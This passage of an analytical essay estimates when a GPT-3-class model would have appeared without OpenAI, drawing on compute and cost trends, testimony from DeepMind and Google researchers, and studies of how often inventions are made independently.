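Cottier removed GPT-3 from his trend lines but kept OpenAI's earlier models. The sizes of other companies' dense models allow a rough check. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in October 2018, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion, 50 times as many, in February 2020. At that pace, a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, would have been expected in late November 2020, six months after the GPT-3 paper. Measuring from Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter model of September 2019 to Turing-NLG gives a slower pace and a date of June 2021, about a year after the paper. Lines through two points are unreliable, but both dates fall within Cottier's range. However, Nvidia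 and Microsoft had seen GPT-2, so these dates only estimate when such a model would have arrived if GPT-2 had existed but GPT-3 had not.

Without OpenAI's bet, growth might also not have been steady. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022) finds that models from 2018 to 2022 fall into two groups. The 102 smaller ones, up to about 20 billion parameters, grew by half an order of magnitude a year. The 27 larger ones, from about 70 billion parameters upwards, showed no growth trend. After GPT-3, developers mostly skipped the sizes in between. One likely reason is that they wanted to match or beat GPT-3. Without it, someone might well have built a model of 40 billion parameters first, then waited to see how well it worked. That would have made the delay longer than a smooth trend suggests.

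### Whether GPT-3 broke the trend

The size of GPT-3's jump is another measure of how unusual it was. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* describes a way to measure jumps in past technologies by choosing a metric, collecting its history, and calculating how many years each jump would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* reports ten events across 37 technological trends that each clearly achieved more than a century of progress at once.

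GPT-3's jump in training compute equaled 17 months of growth on the main language trend line. That is much less than a century, but a century is an unfair benchmark because, at 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, it would mean multiplying compute by 10^80, which no model could do.

GPT-3 used about 14 times the compute that the trend line predicted for May 2020, which was not unusual for an outlier. The ratio was 11 for Meena, 18 for the 2014 translation model and 350 for GNMT. All three came from Google, which had therefore run far ahead of the trend in language at least three times in six years. This is the best evidence in the compute data that OpenAI was not the only organisation willing to make an unusually large training run.

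Test scores suggest a somewhat bigger break. GPT-3 was about three and a half doublings larger than any earlier dense model. At the earlier rate of 1.5 points per doubling, it should have beaten the previous best score on LAMBADA, the last-word test, by about five points. It beat that score by eight points without worked examples and by 18 with them. Some of the 18-point gain came from the examples, which showed the model what kind of answer to give. But a researcher who extrapolated from the recent scores, as some did, would have underestimated what a model this large could do and would have had less reason to pay for it.

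### What a later rival would have needed

A rival that reached this point in 2021 would have needed less compute than OpenAI did, because training methods keep improving. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

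This shortens the wait that the trend predicts. In May 2020 GPT-3 was 1.13 orders of magnitude above the main language line (17 months at 0.8 a year). The line was rising by 0.067 orders of magnitude a month. If the compute needed to match GPT-3 halved every 8 months, it fell by 0.038 a month, so the gap closed from both sides:

1.13 ÷ (0.067 + 0.038) ≈ 11 months

The two ends of Ho and colleagues' interval give 5 and 14 months. Cottier's threshold for a GPT-3-class model, 10^23 FLOP, gives a similar result. The main language trend line reaches that threshold in early March 2021, between nine and ten months after the GPT-3 paper.

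The threshold is less helpful with the shifted trend. A line ten times higher reaches 10^23 FLOP in January 2020, when Google published Meena, a model with enough compute but too little data to count. Even a perfect forecast of how much compute a laboratory will use cannot predict whether it will build something like GPT-3.

Allowing for large outliers and better methods, the trend lines predict a comparable model between two months and a year after GPT-3's paper. Cottier's first estimate of 25 months is too long for the first such model, because it is for a typical one.

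### Who could have paid for GPT-3

The trend in training compute is mostly a trend in spending. *On AI and Compute* cites the researcher Ryan Carey, who pointed out that the amount of compute a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in the largest runs. Companies made up the difference by spending more, which cannot continue indefinitely. *AI and Compute*, a report from the think tank Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the trend and found that by June 2026, one leading model would cost more than the whole US economy produces in a year. Assuming that compute per dollar doubled every four years only moved the date to November. June 2026 passed without anyone spending a sum like that. The trend lasts only as long as some company keeps choosing to spend more, and it can't be used to predict which company that will be.

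Cottier's summary for Rethink Priorities puts the cost of GPT-3's final run at $12 million (90% interval $5 million to $33 million) and the computing bill, including preliminary experiments and failed attempts, at $49 million (90% interval $15 million to $130 million). Other costs were small in comparison. He estimates that collecting the raw training text cost well under $1 million, and that salaries for a typical project of this kind came to about $1.7 million.

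A laboratory deciding in 2019 had to consider the larger figure, because it had no published method to follow and would have had to pay for its own mistakes. By 2022, better chips and two more years of published methods and software had made a copy much cheaper. Meta's OPT-175B cost about $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in total.

Few organisations could risk $49 million on one language model in 2019, but several of OpenAI's competitors could. Google trained Meena with a bit over a third of GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $4 million at Cottier's price for GPT-3's final run. The compute for DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero would have cost about $6 million at the same price. These figures are rough because both laboratories used Google's own chips. Microsoft owned the data centre in which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Universities and small companies could not risk that much money.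 Cottier found that up to 2022 every publicly known GPT-3-class model came from a company that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one.

The hardware could in principle have been very cheap. *Are we in an AI overhang?* calculates a minimum price of $25 per petaflop/s-day (a day's work for a machine performing 10^15 operations a second), based on consumer graphics cards at $1,000 each. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, so the minimum is around $90,000, less than a hundredth of Cottier's estimate. The essay's author did not think anyone could get that much out of the cards, since otherwise GPT-3 would have come much sooner. But as Gwern argues, even the actual bill was large only by the standards of machine learning, and modest for a big company or a government.

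Money, then, was not the obstacle for Google, DeepMind and Microsoft. Cottier thinks OpenAI was willing to spend it sooner, and that this was the main difference between OpenAI and Google in particular. Approval might have been hard to win elsewhere, judging by how researchers first received the GPT-3 paper. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that many of them scoffed at the waste of training a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on tests. If people thought so with the results in front of them, a manager would have needed unusual confidence to approve $49 million before there were any. Relying on the trend lines means assuming that someone would have had that confidence on schedule. Google's earlier outliers make that plausible, but only the plans of people inside the rival laboratories can show whether anyone had it for language models in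 2020.

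## What people inside DeepMind and Google have said

Several people who worked at DeepMind and Google have described how those companies treated language models before GPT-3. At both, somebody wanted to train a much larger model before OpenAI announced one, but it is less clear that either company would have funded it. A researcher can want a large model for years without getting the chips, so what a company approved is better evidence about timing than what someone believed. Most of these people also spoke after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when they knew that OpenAI's bet had succeeded.

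### DeepMind started before GPT-3

The most direct witness is Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that the people who worked on Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, "but GPT-3 did add an organizational push." Irving was well placed to know, since he is listed last on the Gopher paper, a position that usually goes to a senior leader of the work.

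Irving also said the team started early because it wanted language models for communicating with people and for what he called recursion-based alignment schemes, which are proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In a typical version, a model repeatedly breaks a hard question into smaller ones until a person can check each piece. These methods require a model that handles language well, so the team had its own reason to build a bigger one.

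That motive did not require a model of any particular size. A team could have scaled up to only 20 billion parameters, slightly more than the largest dense model of early 2020. Irving's remark is good evidence that DeepMind would have trained larger language models without GPT-3, but weaker evidence that it would have trained one of Gopher's size by the end of 2020.

Irving left OpenAI eight months after it announced GPT-2 and arrived at DeepMind in the month when, by Cottier's estimate, GPT-3 finished training. Nothing in his remark suggests that he brought knowledge of GPT-3 with him, but he must have known how seriously OpenAI took scale. If DeepMind's work began soon after he arrived, it is not a clear case of a second laboratory having the same idea independently.

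How much this matters depends on which OpenAI work we imagine never happened. Without GPT-3 alone, Irving could still have moved to DeepMind with the same convictions, and DeepMind could still have started early. Without GPT-2 and the scaling laws as well, he would have had less to bring, and DeepMind might have started later or not at all.

### Why Hassabis doubted language models

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it at the time, was sceptical about learning from language. He explained why to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, and UX Magazine published the conversation in an excerpt from Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026). According to Mallaby, DeepMind's founding business plan had already listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among influential but mistaken hypotheses.

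One of Hassabis's reasons was what he called the grounding problem. A system that has only read about the world may connect the word "dog" with the word "legs" without connecting either to a real dog. Hassabis doubted that anyone could learn from Wikipedia alone that a dropped glass will smash, or what it feels like to pick one up. He expected an intelligent machine would have to act in the world, or at least in a game that simulated it. He now thinks language contains more of this knowledge than he assumed, and that models also pick it up from the people who rate their answers.

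His other reason was that he had assumed the range of possible human behaviour contained perhaps 10^50 bits of information, so all the text on the internet would cover a negligible part of it. He now puts the figure at about ten trillion bits, because the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet seem enough to capture most of what people do.

The doubt about quantity probably did more to delay a large model. Someone who believes the world's text is many orders of magnitude too small has little reason to pay for a model a hundred times larger. OpenAI's scaling laws would not have changed Hassabis's mind, because they predict how well a model guesses the next word, and he doubted that good guessing would amount to understanding. GPT-3 was a better argument because it could already pick up new tasks from a few examples after training on 300 billion tokens, about 2% of his 14 trillion words.

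Hassabis was speaking after ChatGPT, and he dated his old view loosely, to "five or ten years ago". Counting back from his meetings with Mallaby, that could mean any time from about 2013 to 2020, so he may have changed his mind before GPT-3 or because of it. But his account is more credible because he was admitting a mistake while he still ran the company. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, in August 2026.

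Other parts of Mallaby's book suggest that the doubts went beyond Hassabis. *Book review*, a discussion of it on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hassabis and his colleagues disparaging OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer concludes that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and so fell behind for a while. The date can't be exact, since OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, but this attitude would have made a large language model hard to propose at DeepMind.

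Irving and Hassabis can both be right, because a small team can start work on something the head of the lab doubts, especially if it is useful for safety research. But Gopher took more than four times as much compute as Google's chatbot Meena, and a run of that size probably needed support from leadership. Irving's "organizational push" may well have been when it got that support.

### Why DeepMind did not go first

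In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay written after ChatGPT came out, a former DeepMind researcher looks to the laboratory's culture for an explanation. The essay takes it as obvious that DeepMind had the technical ability and the resources, and argues that it lacked a reason to use them.

DeepMind's best-known projects had clear goals, such as beating the best Go players or accurately predicting the shapes of proteins. GPT-3 had no such target, and nobody knew in advance how long a model would have to train before the result was interesting. DeepMind also measured success by papers in elite journals and conferences, whose reviewers tended to reject engineering work for lack of novelty. According to the essay, such an organisation was very unlikely to invest heavily in a project with no obvious route to a journal like *Nature*. OpenAI, by contrast, was under pressure to prove itself,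 because in 2019 many people saw it as a company without a clear focus.

The first of these explanations fits what DeepMind had done before. In 2017 it trained AlphaGo Zero with about half the compute later used for GPT-3, so it was willing to do a very large training run when it had a clear measure of success. GPT-3 provided one for language models by setting scores to beat. Training a large language model was also much less risky once OpenAI had done it.

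DeepMind's preference for elite papers would not have gone away easily, and if it was the main obstacle, the delay without GPT-3 could have been long. But the author was explaining a known result, and almost any feature of a lab's culture can seem decisive in hindsight. The essay also omits the work that Irving says was under way by late 2019 or early 2020. Unless Irving was wrong about the dates, DeepMind's culture slowed the work but did not prevent it.

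### What the push was worth in months

Irving did not say how much time the push saved. DeepMind began training Gopher about six months after the GPT-3 paper, so the time saved depends on how much faster the push made the remaining work.

| Speed of the work with the push | Time the work would have taken without it | Delay to Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 7.5 months | 1.5 months |
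| Twice as fast | 12 months | 6 months |
| Three times as fast | 18 months | 12 months |

The middle row happens to match Cottier's best guess that knowing about GPT-3 sped up scaling work at both DeepMind and Google by six months. His 90% interval of 1 to 18 months covers every row. A six-month delay would have put the end of Gopher's training in about June 2021.

Neither Irving nor Cottier could say where the push came from. People at DeepMind may have heard about GPT-3 before OpenAI published it, or been persuaded by the paper, or by the excitement that followed when people with early access posted examples on Twitter in the summer of 2020. If the excitement moved DeepMind's leaders, they had only about four months to act before training began, and much of the preparation must already have been done. In his summary for Rethink Priorities, Cottier ranked publicity as the biggest factor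 that accelerated GPT-3-like models in general, but he was very uncertain that it had much influence on the leading laboratories.

The table also assumes that DeepMind would have built the same model later, but without GPT-3 it might have trained a smaller one first. A 50-billion-parameter model, trained in November 2020 on 300 billion tokens, would have used about 9 × 10^22 FLOP and fallen just short of Cottier's threshold. If DeepMind had then needed another year to pass the threshold, the delay would have been about a year, even though its first large run was on schedule.

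### Google's plan for 100 billion parameters

The best evidence that Google was on an independent path to large language models comes from Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 and its rivals use. Shazeer (2025), in *Hot Chips Keynote*, reproduced slides headed "Flashback to 2018" that compared two language models trained on Wikipedia, one with 33 million parameters and one with 5 billion, more than three times as many as GPT-2. Given only the title, each wrote an article about Abraham Lincoln. The small model described him as a voodoo activist. The large one wrote a plausible encyclopedia entry, but with the wrong birthplace and impossible dates.

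Shazeer then estimated the computation needed to train a far bigger model. He used the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, and assumed that the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the model's size. A model ten times larger would therefore need ten times as many operations per token and ten times as many tokens, or a hundred times as much computation in total. He calculated that training a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens would take a machine performing 10^17 operations a second for a week, and his next slide read "So build a supercomputer".

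| | Shazeer's 2018 plan | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 175 billion |
| Tokens processed | 100 billion | 300 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^22 | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| Training time | 7 days | 14.8 days |
| Operations per second | 1 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^17 |

The planned model would have used a fifth of GPT-3's compute, which is below Cottier's threshold. It was more like PanGu-alpha, a large but lightly trained Chinese model from 2021, than GPT-3. But it was the right kind of model, and Shazeer was thinking about it at least a year before OpenAI trained GPT-3.

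Shazeer's cost estimate was optimistic. He priced one of Google's cloud machines at $1.35 an hour and assumed it could do 10^14 operations a second. A week on a thousand of them would cost about $227,000. At the same price and speed, GPT-3's final run would have cost about $1.2 million, a tenth of Cottier's estimate. Cottier was pricing different chips, but a gap that wide suggests Shazeer's figure was a minimum. Even ten times his figure would have been a small sum for Google.

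The slides need some caution because Shazeer chose them seven years later and has an obvious interest in having been right early, whoever employs him. He followed them with one that read "I Told You So". He was working for Google then but has since left, and in June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI adds Google Gemini co-lead as competition for AI talent intensifies* (2026). Still, the details fit 2018, when Google researchers published Mesh-TensorFlow, the software that the slides recommend for splitting a model across many chips. Google therefore had a basic version of that software well before it trained GShard.

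Shazeer's plan also shows less of OpenAI's influence than anything from DeepMind. The slides credit Radford and colleagues at OpenAI for the method, used in the first GPT, of training a model on general text and then adapting it to particular tasks. The plan could not have drawn on GPT-3 or the scaling laws, because neither existed yet. It is one of the few pieces of testimony that would still exist if OpenAI had stopped scaling after the first GPT.

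Journalists have also reported that Shazeer circulated a memo about Meena inside Google, arguing that language models would eventually take up most of the world's computing power. Google has not published the memo, and it is unclear from the second-hand accounts whether he asked for a particular model or budget. The memo supports what the slides already show about Shazeer's views but adds little about what Google was prepared to do.

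### Who got the chips at Google

Some people at OpenAI expected Shazeer to beat them. David Luan, who led engineering there, said in Latent Space's 2024 podcast *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* that he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3. Google had the compute and had invented most of the underlying technology, and Shazeer had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model. Luan assumed OpenAI was duplicating Shazeer's work. He said that if Google had given Shazeer half of its TPU chips, it "would have destroyed us."

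Luan's fear shows how strong Google looked from outside, but it isn't evidence of an actual project, and he later concluded that it was unfounded. After leaving OpenAI, he led Google's work on large language models for about a year and found what he thought was the explanation. Google Brain, the company's main AI research group, allocated its chips through an internal market, where researchers used credits to buy chips at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to do a giant run had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan thought that a research leader should have moved chips from weaker projects to the most promising one, and that Google had no habit of doing so.

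This is the most specific account of why a company full of people who could build GPT-3 did not build it. Its source had worked at both companies, but he was also explaining a victory he had played a part in, and he credited it to OpenAI's willingness to focus and take big swings. He also saw Google's internal market for chips from the inside only after he had left OpenAI, so he was applying what he saw then to earlier years. If the market worked the same way in both periods, GPT-3 had not immediately changed how Google allocated its chips.

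The market did allow some large runs. Meena, a far smaller model, took nearly twice the compute that Shazeer's plan for a 100-billion-parameter model required. Shazeer lists Meena among the projects that have occupied him since 2018, though he did not co-write its paper. His plan would have taken about 16 days on the machine that trained Meena, so a shortage of chips cannot be the whole explanation. Someone also had to decide that a very large model was the best use of the chips, and then do the harder engineering.

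Google's researchers had another way of building large models, mixture of experts, which suited a company where chips were hard to get. Shazeer worked on the method in 2016, and in his slides he sums it up as "More Parameters" and "Not more computation". With Switch Transformer, he got his trillion-parameter model within months of the GPT-3 paper, though it was not comparable to GPT-3. Left to itself, Google might have continued this way for some time, building models with ever more parameters but none in GPT-3's class.

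Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, broadly agrees with Luan that Google held back. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Brin (2025) said that Google "for sure messed up", underinvested after publishing the transformer paper in 2017, and "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute". He said OpenAI saw the opportunity, helped by people who had left Google, such as Ilya Sutskever. He also said that Google had been afraid to release chatbots, but that fear better explains when the public got chatbots than when Google could have trained a large model.

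Brin's admission is useful evidence because it does not flatter his own company, but he is a poor witness to particular decisions. According to *Book review*, Mallaby's account suggests that Google's founders understood the future of AI better than its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but were not active enough in the company to change its course. Brin said only that the underinvestment lasted "for a number of years". It must have eased by 2022, because Google had published PaLM by April of that year.

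Jeff Dean, who led much of Google's AI work, believed in scale years before GPT-3. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer — 25 years at Google*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a network his team trained in the early days of Google Brain, using ten million frames from YouTube videos and 16,000 processor cores. It was perhaps 50 times larger than any earlier network, and it improved on the best result in a well-known image-recognition test by 60%. Dean concluded that Google should keep making networks bigger. This led to larger networks of many kinds, but nobody at Google made a single large bet on text as OpenAI did.

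Google did eventually make such a bet with PaLM. The model is named after Pathways, Dean's plan for software that could train very large models across many chips, and Google first described Pathways publicly in 2021. But neither Dean nor Shazeer seems to have explained in public how Google came to approve PaLM. Both projects became public after GPT-3, so without an account of their origins it is hard to tell from them what Google would have done on its own.

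LaMDA is a better guide to how soon Google could have acted. A team that had won one month of chip time for Meena could plausibly have won two months for the next chatbot, about what LaMDA took, without Google giving half its TPUs to one researcher or abolishing its internal market. LaMDA existed by August 2021. If Cottier is right that GPT-3 sped Google up by six months, Google would otherwise have had a GPT-3-class model by February 2022 at the latest, provided the team still chose to make the network larger.

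## How often inventions are made twice

Irving, Shazeer and Luan saw only the history in which OpenAI went first, so other inventions offer a wider comparison. For more than a century, scholars have collected cases in which people independently made the same discovery. If the second inventor has usually come soon after the first, a second GPT-3 was probably close too.

### The case for inevitability

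In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they argued that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railroad, which at least six men claimed to have thought of independently. Given railroads and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

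The sociologist Robert Merton (1961) went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, quotes his hypothesis that every discovery is in principle a multiple, even if only one person seems to have made it. One of his examples is the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown after his death, and other people made them again. This is the closest case in the literature to OpenAI training GPT-3 and keeping it secret, although it doesn't show how soon others would have built the same model.

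Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that rediscovery depends on the necessary knowledge and tools having accumulated and on an appreciable number of investigators paying attention to the problem. He pointed out that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many capable people it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time. If too few are working on it, he warned, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable". For GPT-3, the number of investigators is the doubtful condition, since only a few companies could have paid for such a model.

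### Counting the inventions that lists leave out

The main objection to this argument is that a list of multiples leaves out every invention that nobody else was about to make, so it cannot show how common multiples are. To measure that, one has to start from all the ideas in a field and count how many occurred to more than one person.

The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure how often this happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. The best data come from structural biology, where researchers normally deposit each new protein structure in a shared database before they publish. The deposits stay confidential until publication, so researchers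 can use them to see when two teams were working on the same protein without knowing it.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and checked whether anyone else had been working on each. His count includes inventions that had only one inventor, because he didn't start from a list of those known to have been made more than once.

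| Ideas counted | Share that more than one party had |
|---|---|
| US patents with a dispute over who invented first, 1998–2014 | about 0.02% |
| Academic projects, 1966 survey | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| US patents reinvented within the next decade | at most about 8% |
| Major inventions, with a second success or near-success | 38% |
| Major inventions, with any second effort or plausible description | 55% |

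The wide range is probably due mainly to differences in how important the work is. Clancy reports that many more teams work on proteins that are likely to attract many citations, and that the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. He concludes that the core of human knowledge is secure, but that most individual papers and patents would not reappear within twenty years if someone erased them.

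Major inventions are clearly the better comparison for GPT-3, but it may have been less likely than most of them to be made twice. Clancy thinks ideas are most fragile when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people work on them. Many researchers doubted that a much larger language model was worth building, even after they had seen one. Potter replies that his list includes such inventions and the rate of duplication is still high, but he calls this weak evidence because he did not count them separately.

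By May 2020 GPT-3 had a second inventor only in a weak sense. Potter counts a description as a second invention if the mechanism could plausibly have worked. His example is Julius Lillienfeld, who filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs sought a patent for its own. Shazeer's 2018 plan for a model with 100 billion parameters would count in the same way, though Google could have built that model and Lillienfeld almost certainly could not have built his device. The work that Irving says DeepMind had begun might count as a serious effort, but the public record contains no independent success.

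Gopher came afterwards, and Potter tries to exclude inventions that merely derive from the first. Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanising rubber, but apparently only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. DeepMind depended less on OpenAI's work than Hancock did on Goodyear's, because it had started earlier, but it did have OpenAI's paper.

### How long the second inventor takes

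The gaps between inventors of the same thing can be very short. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray. Kelly mentions three chemistry discoveries that different people made within about a month of each other. Potter's examples include two jet engines that first ran in 1938 and 1939, two electron microscopes from 1931 and 1932, and two steam turbines from 1882 and 1884. Next to these, DeepMind's lag of ten to fourteen months behind OpenAI looks ordinary.

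But people remember these cases because the gaps were short. Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* says that most of Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases fell within the same decade, which is far too coarse to tell six months from three years. The largest modern collection, of 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers, also favors short gaps. Its creator, writing for INSEAD Knowledge, lists the number of months between publications as one measure of how alike two papers are, so a paper that repeated a discovery ten years later would be unlikely to appear there.

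An idea can also be around for a long time before anyone makes it work. According to Potter, inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first operated his. An electric telegraph was proposed in 1804, 28 years before Samuel Morse began work on his, apparently unaware of the earlier ones.

Clancy takes a more systematic approach. The table gives the time by which there is a 50% chance that someone else has published an idea, assuming the chance of this happening is the same every year.

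| Chance per year | Chance that nobody has done it after 20 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 50% | almost none | 1 year |
| 75% | almost none | 6 months |

For the yearly chance that someone else makes the same discovery, Clancy uses 2% to 3% for a typical paper and 10% as an illustration for an important one. The trend in training compute pointed to a wait of a year or less for another model like GPT-3, which requires a chance of at least 50% a year. So if OpenAI gained only a few months, GPT-3 was far more likely to have a second inventor than even an important scientific paper.

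The chance that another laboratory would develop large language models without OpenAI was probably rising, because computing was getting cheaper, training methods were improving, and several well-funded laboratories were already building larger models. Language-model researchers in 2019 also read each other's papers and moved between each other's laboratories. Clancy describes how scientists on opposite sides of the First World War, by contrast, drifted towards different topics once journals stopped arriving on time, and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%.

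Merton's point about numbers still applies. Suppose, with invented figures, that three rivals each had an independent 30% chance per year of building a GPT-3-class model. The chance that at least one of them would succeed is 66% within a year and reaches 50% after about eight months. With only one such rival, it would take 23 months to reach 50%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether Google, DeepMind and Microsoft were all serious candidates or only one of them was.

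### Who had the ingredients

Ogburn and Thomas's argument can be tested on GPT-3 by listing what a laboratory needed to build it and asking who had each part.

| Ingredient | An early holder | Position by early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer | Google, 2017 | Published and widely used |
| Evidence that error falls predictably with scale | Baidu, 2017 | Published; OpenAI added curves for transformers in January 2020 |
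| Text from the whole web | Google, 2007 | Google and OpenAI both trained on it |
| Software for splitting a model across chips | Google, 2018 | Nvidia's version was public |
| Enough chips | Google | Google had run 1,024 TPUs for a month on one model |

The second row matters most to OpenAI's claim to originality. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks on steadily larger datasets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, the error fell along a power law, the same kind of curve that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI later fitted. Baidu had therefore published the basic pattern more than two years before OpenAI's scaling laws and a year before GPT-2.

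The Baidu paper was less useful to someone deciding whether to build GPT-3. Its language models were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time, and it concentrated on the effect of more data. Kaplan and colleagues used transformers and worked out how to divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and more text. A rival with only the Baidu result would have had reason to expect steady gains from scale, but would have needed its own experiments to plan a large model.

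Google had worked with web-scale text long before GPT-3. Jeff Dean told Patel that in 2007 his team processed two trillion words for a translation system, more than six times the number of tokens that GPT-3 saw in training. The team built a table of how often each five-word sequence occurred, spread across 200 machines, rather than a neural network. Patel asked whether they had thought at the time that a more sophisticated version would amount to intelligence, and Shazeer answered, "Not really." He changed his mind when he saw the early neural language models. Predicting the next word then seemed to him the best problem in the world, because it was simple to state, had almost unlimited training data, and would require a machine to be able to do nearly anything.

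Dean had also been splitting neural networks across processors since his undergraduate thesis in 1990, when he tried two methods on a 32-processor machine. One gave every processor a copy of the model and a share of the examples. The other put different parts of the model on different processors, as a model of GPT-3's size requires. He had hoped 32 processors would be enough to train impressive networks, but neural networks needed about a million times more computing power before they worked on real problems.

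In *Who is leading in AI?*, a study for Epoch, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) listed the technical innovations in the ten publicly documented language models with the most training compute as of June 2023, and traced each one to the company that published it first. Google's innovations, not counting DeepMind's, were the most common, and OpenAI's appeared about a third as often. The two OpenAI contributions they single out are giving a model worked examples in its input, which comes from the GPT-3 paper, and instruction tuning, which came later. A rival didn't need either one to train a model like GPT-3.

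This understates OpenAI's part somewhat because, as Shazeer acknowledges in his slides, the general approach to training came from the first GPT. Google also built at least one of the large models of that period, PaLM, and a company probably adopts its own inventions more readily than other people's. Still, the study supports the view that the technical parts were available outside OpenAI, mostly at Google.

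### What was not in the air

The missing step was a decision to spend millions of dollars on a single language model with no benchmark to win. Potter thinks several people make the same invention when an obvious problem, such as rusting steel or lamps that set off explosions in mines, attracts many inventors who draw on the same materials to solve it. Language-model researchers had the same materials, but few of them saw the lack of a 175-billion-parameter model as a problem. DeepMind and Google had their own reasons for holding back, including doubts about learning from text and the way they shared out chips.

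According to Cottier and colleagues, Google led in the size of training runs for much of the 2010s, and the compute used in its largest published run grew about 10 million-fold in 11 years, or roughly fourfold a year. OpenAI's grew about a million-fold in six years, or tenfold a year. These figures run to 2023 and so include GPT-4, which OpenAI built after GPT-3 had shown that scaling worked, but they are consistent with OpenAI being unusually willing to make each run much bigger than the last.

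In 2025 Patel asked Dean and Shazeer whether big ideas are inevitable. Shazeer said the idea did feel like it was in the air, and mentioned earlier work on attention, the transformer's central mechanism. But he added that "you need some group to go do it". Dean called ideas "partially in the air". He said a researcher draws on several existing ideas, finds that part of the problem is still unsolved, and has to solve it.

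Shazeer's answer is more credible because he co-invented the transformer and was playing down his own originality. His examples concern the transformer more than GPT-3, but his distinction fits GPT-3 even better. By OpenAI's own description of its method, very little of GPT-3 was technically new, so most of what remained was for some group to build it.

### What a base rate can settle

The historical record makes it unlikely that large language models would have arrived decades later without OpenAI. Ideas sometimes go undeveloped for that long, but usually because few people are looking for them or some part is missing. Here the parts were public, and people at both Google and DeepMind already wanted larger models.

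Studies of repeated invention are much less help in choosing between a delay of three months and one of two years. Their rates run from 0.02% to 55%, so the answer depends first on which class of inventions GPT-3 belongs to. Even the best match, Potter's major inventions, differs from GPT-3 in how many people could have tried. A nineteenth-century inventor could attempt a reaper in a barn, but a GPT-3-class model in 2020 needed a company with a large computing budget and a manager willing to risk it. Potter's categories also do not measure time, so a rival that finished six months after OpenAI and one that finished three years after it would both count as a second success.

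## An estimate in months

Only a few people have estimated how much sooner DeepMind and Google built their models because GPT-3 existed, and all of them were partly guessing. Neither the trend in training compute nor the history of invention shows the size of this effect. Adding one of these figures to the dates when rivals finished their models gives an estimate of when a GPT-3-class model would have arrived without OpenAI's.

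### Guesses about the effect on rivals

Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up scaling work at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from his estimate that GPT-3 came 11 months ahead of the trend in training compute, then lowered it for two reasons. Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer who had worked with large language models, told him she did not think GPT-3's size and results had surprised leading researchers, although the engineering was impressive. He also thought the trend underweighted the leading companies' growing interest in language models since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans in 2020.

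Cottier started from 11 months, an estimate of how long after the date of the GPT-3 paper a similar model would have appeared if OpenAI had not built GPT-3. DeepMind took seven months from that date, even with the paper to read. If the trend was right and DeepMind would have been first anyway, GPT-3 brought DeepMind's model forward by only about four months. Cottier's six months is close to this, but he reached it by adjusting the 11 months intuitively.

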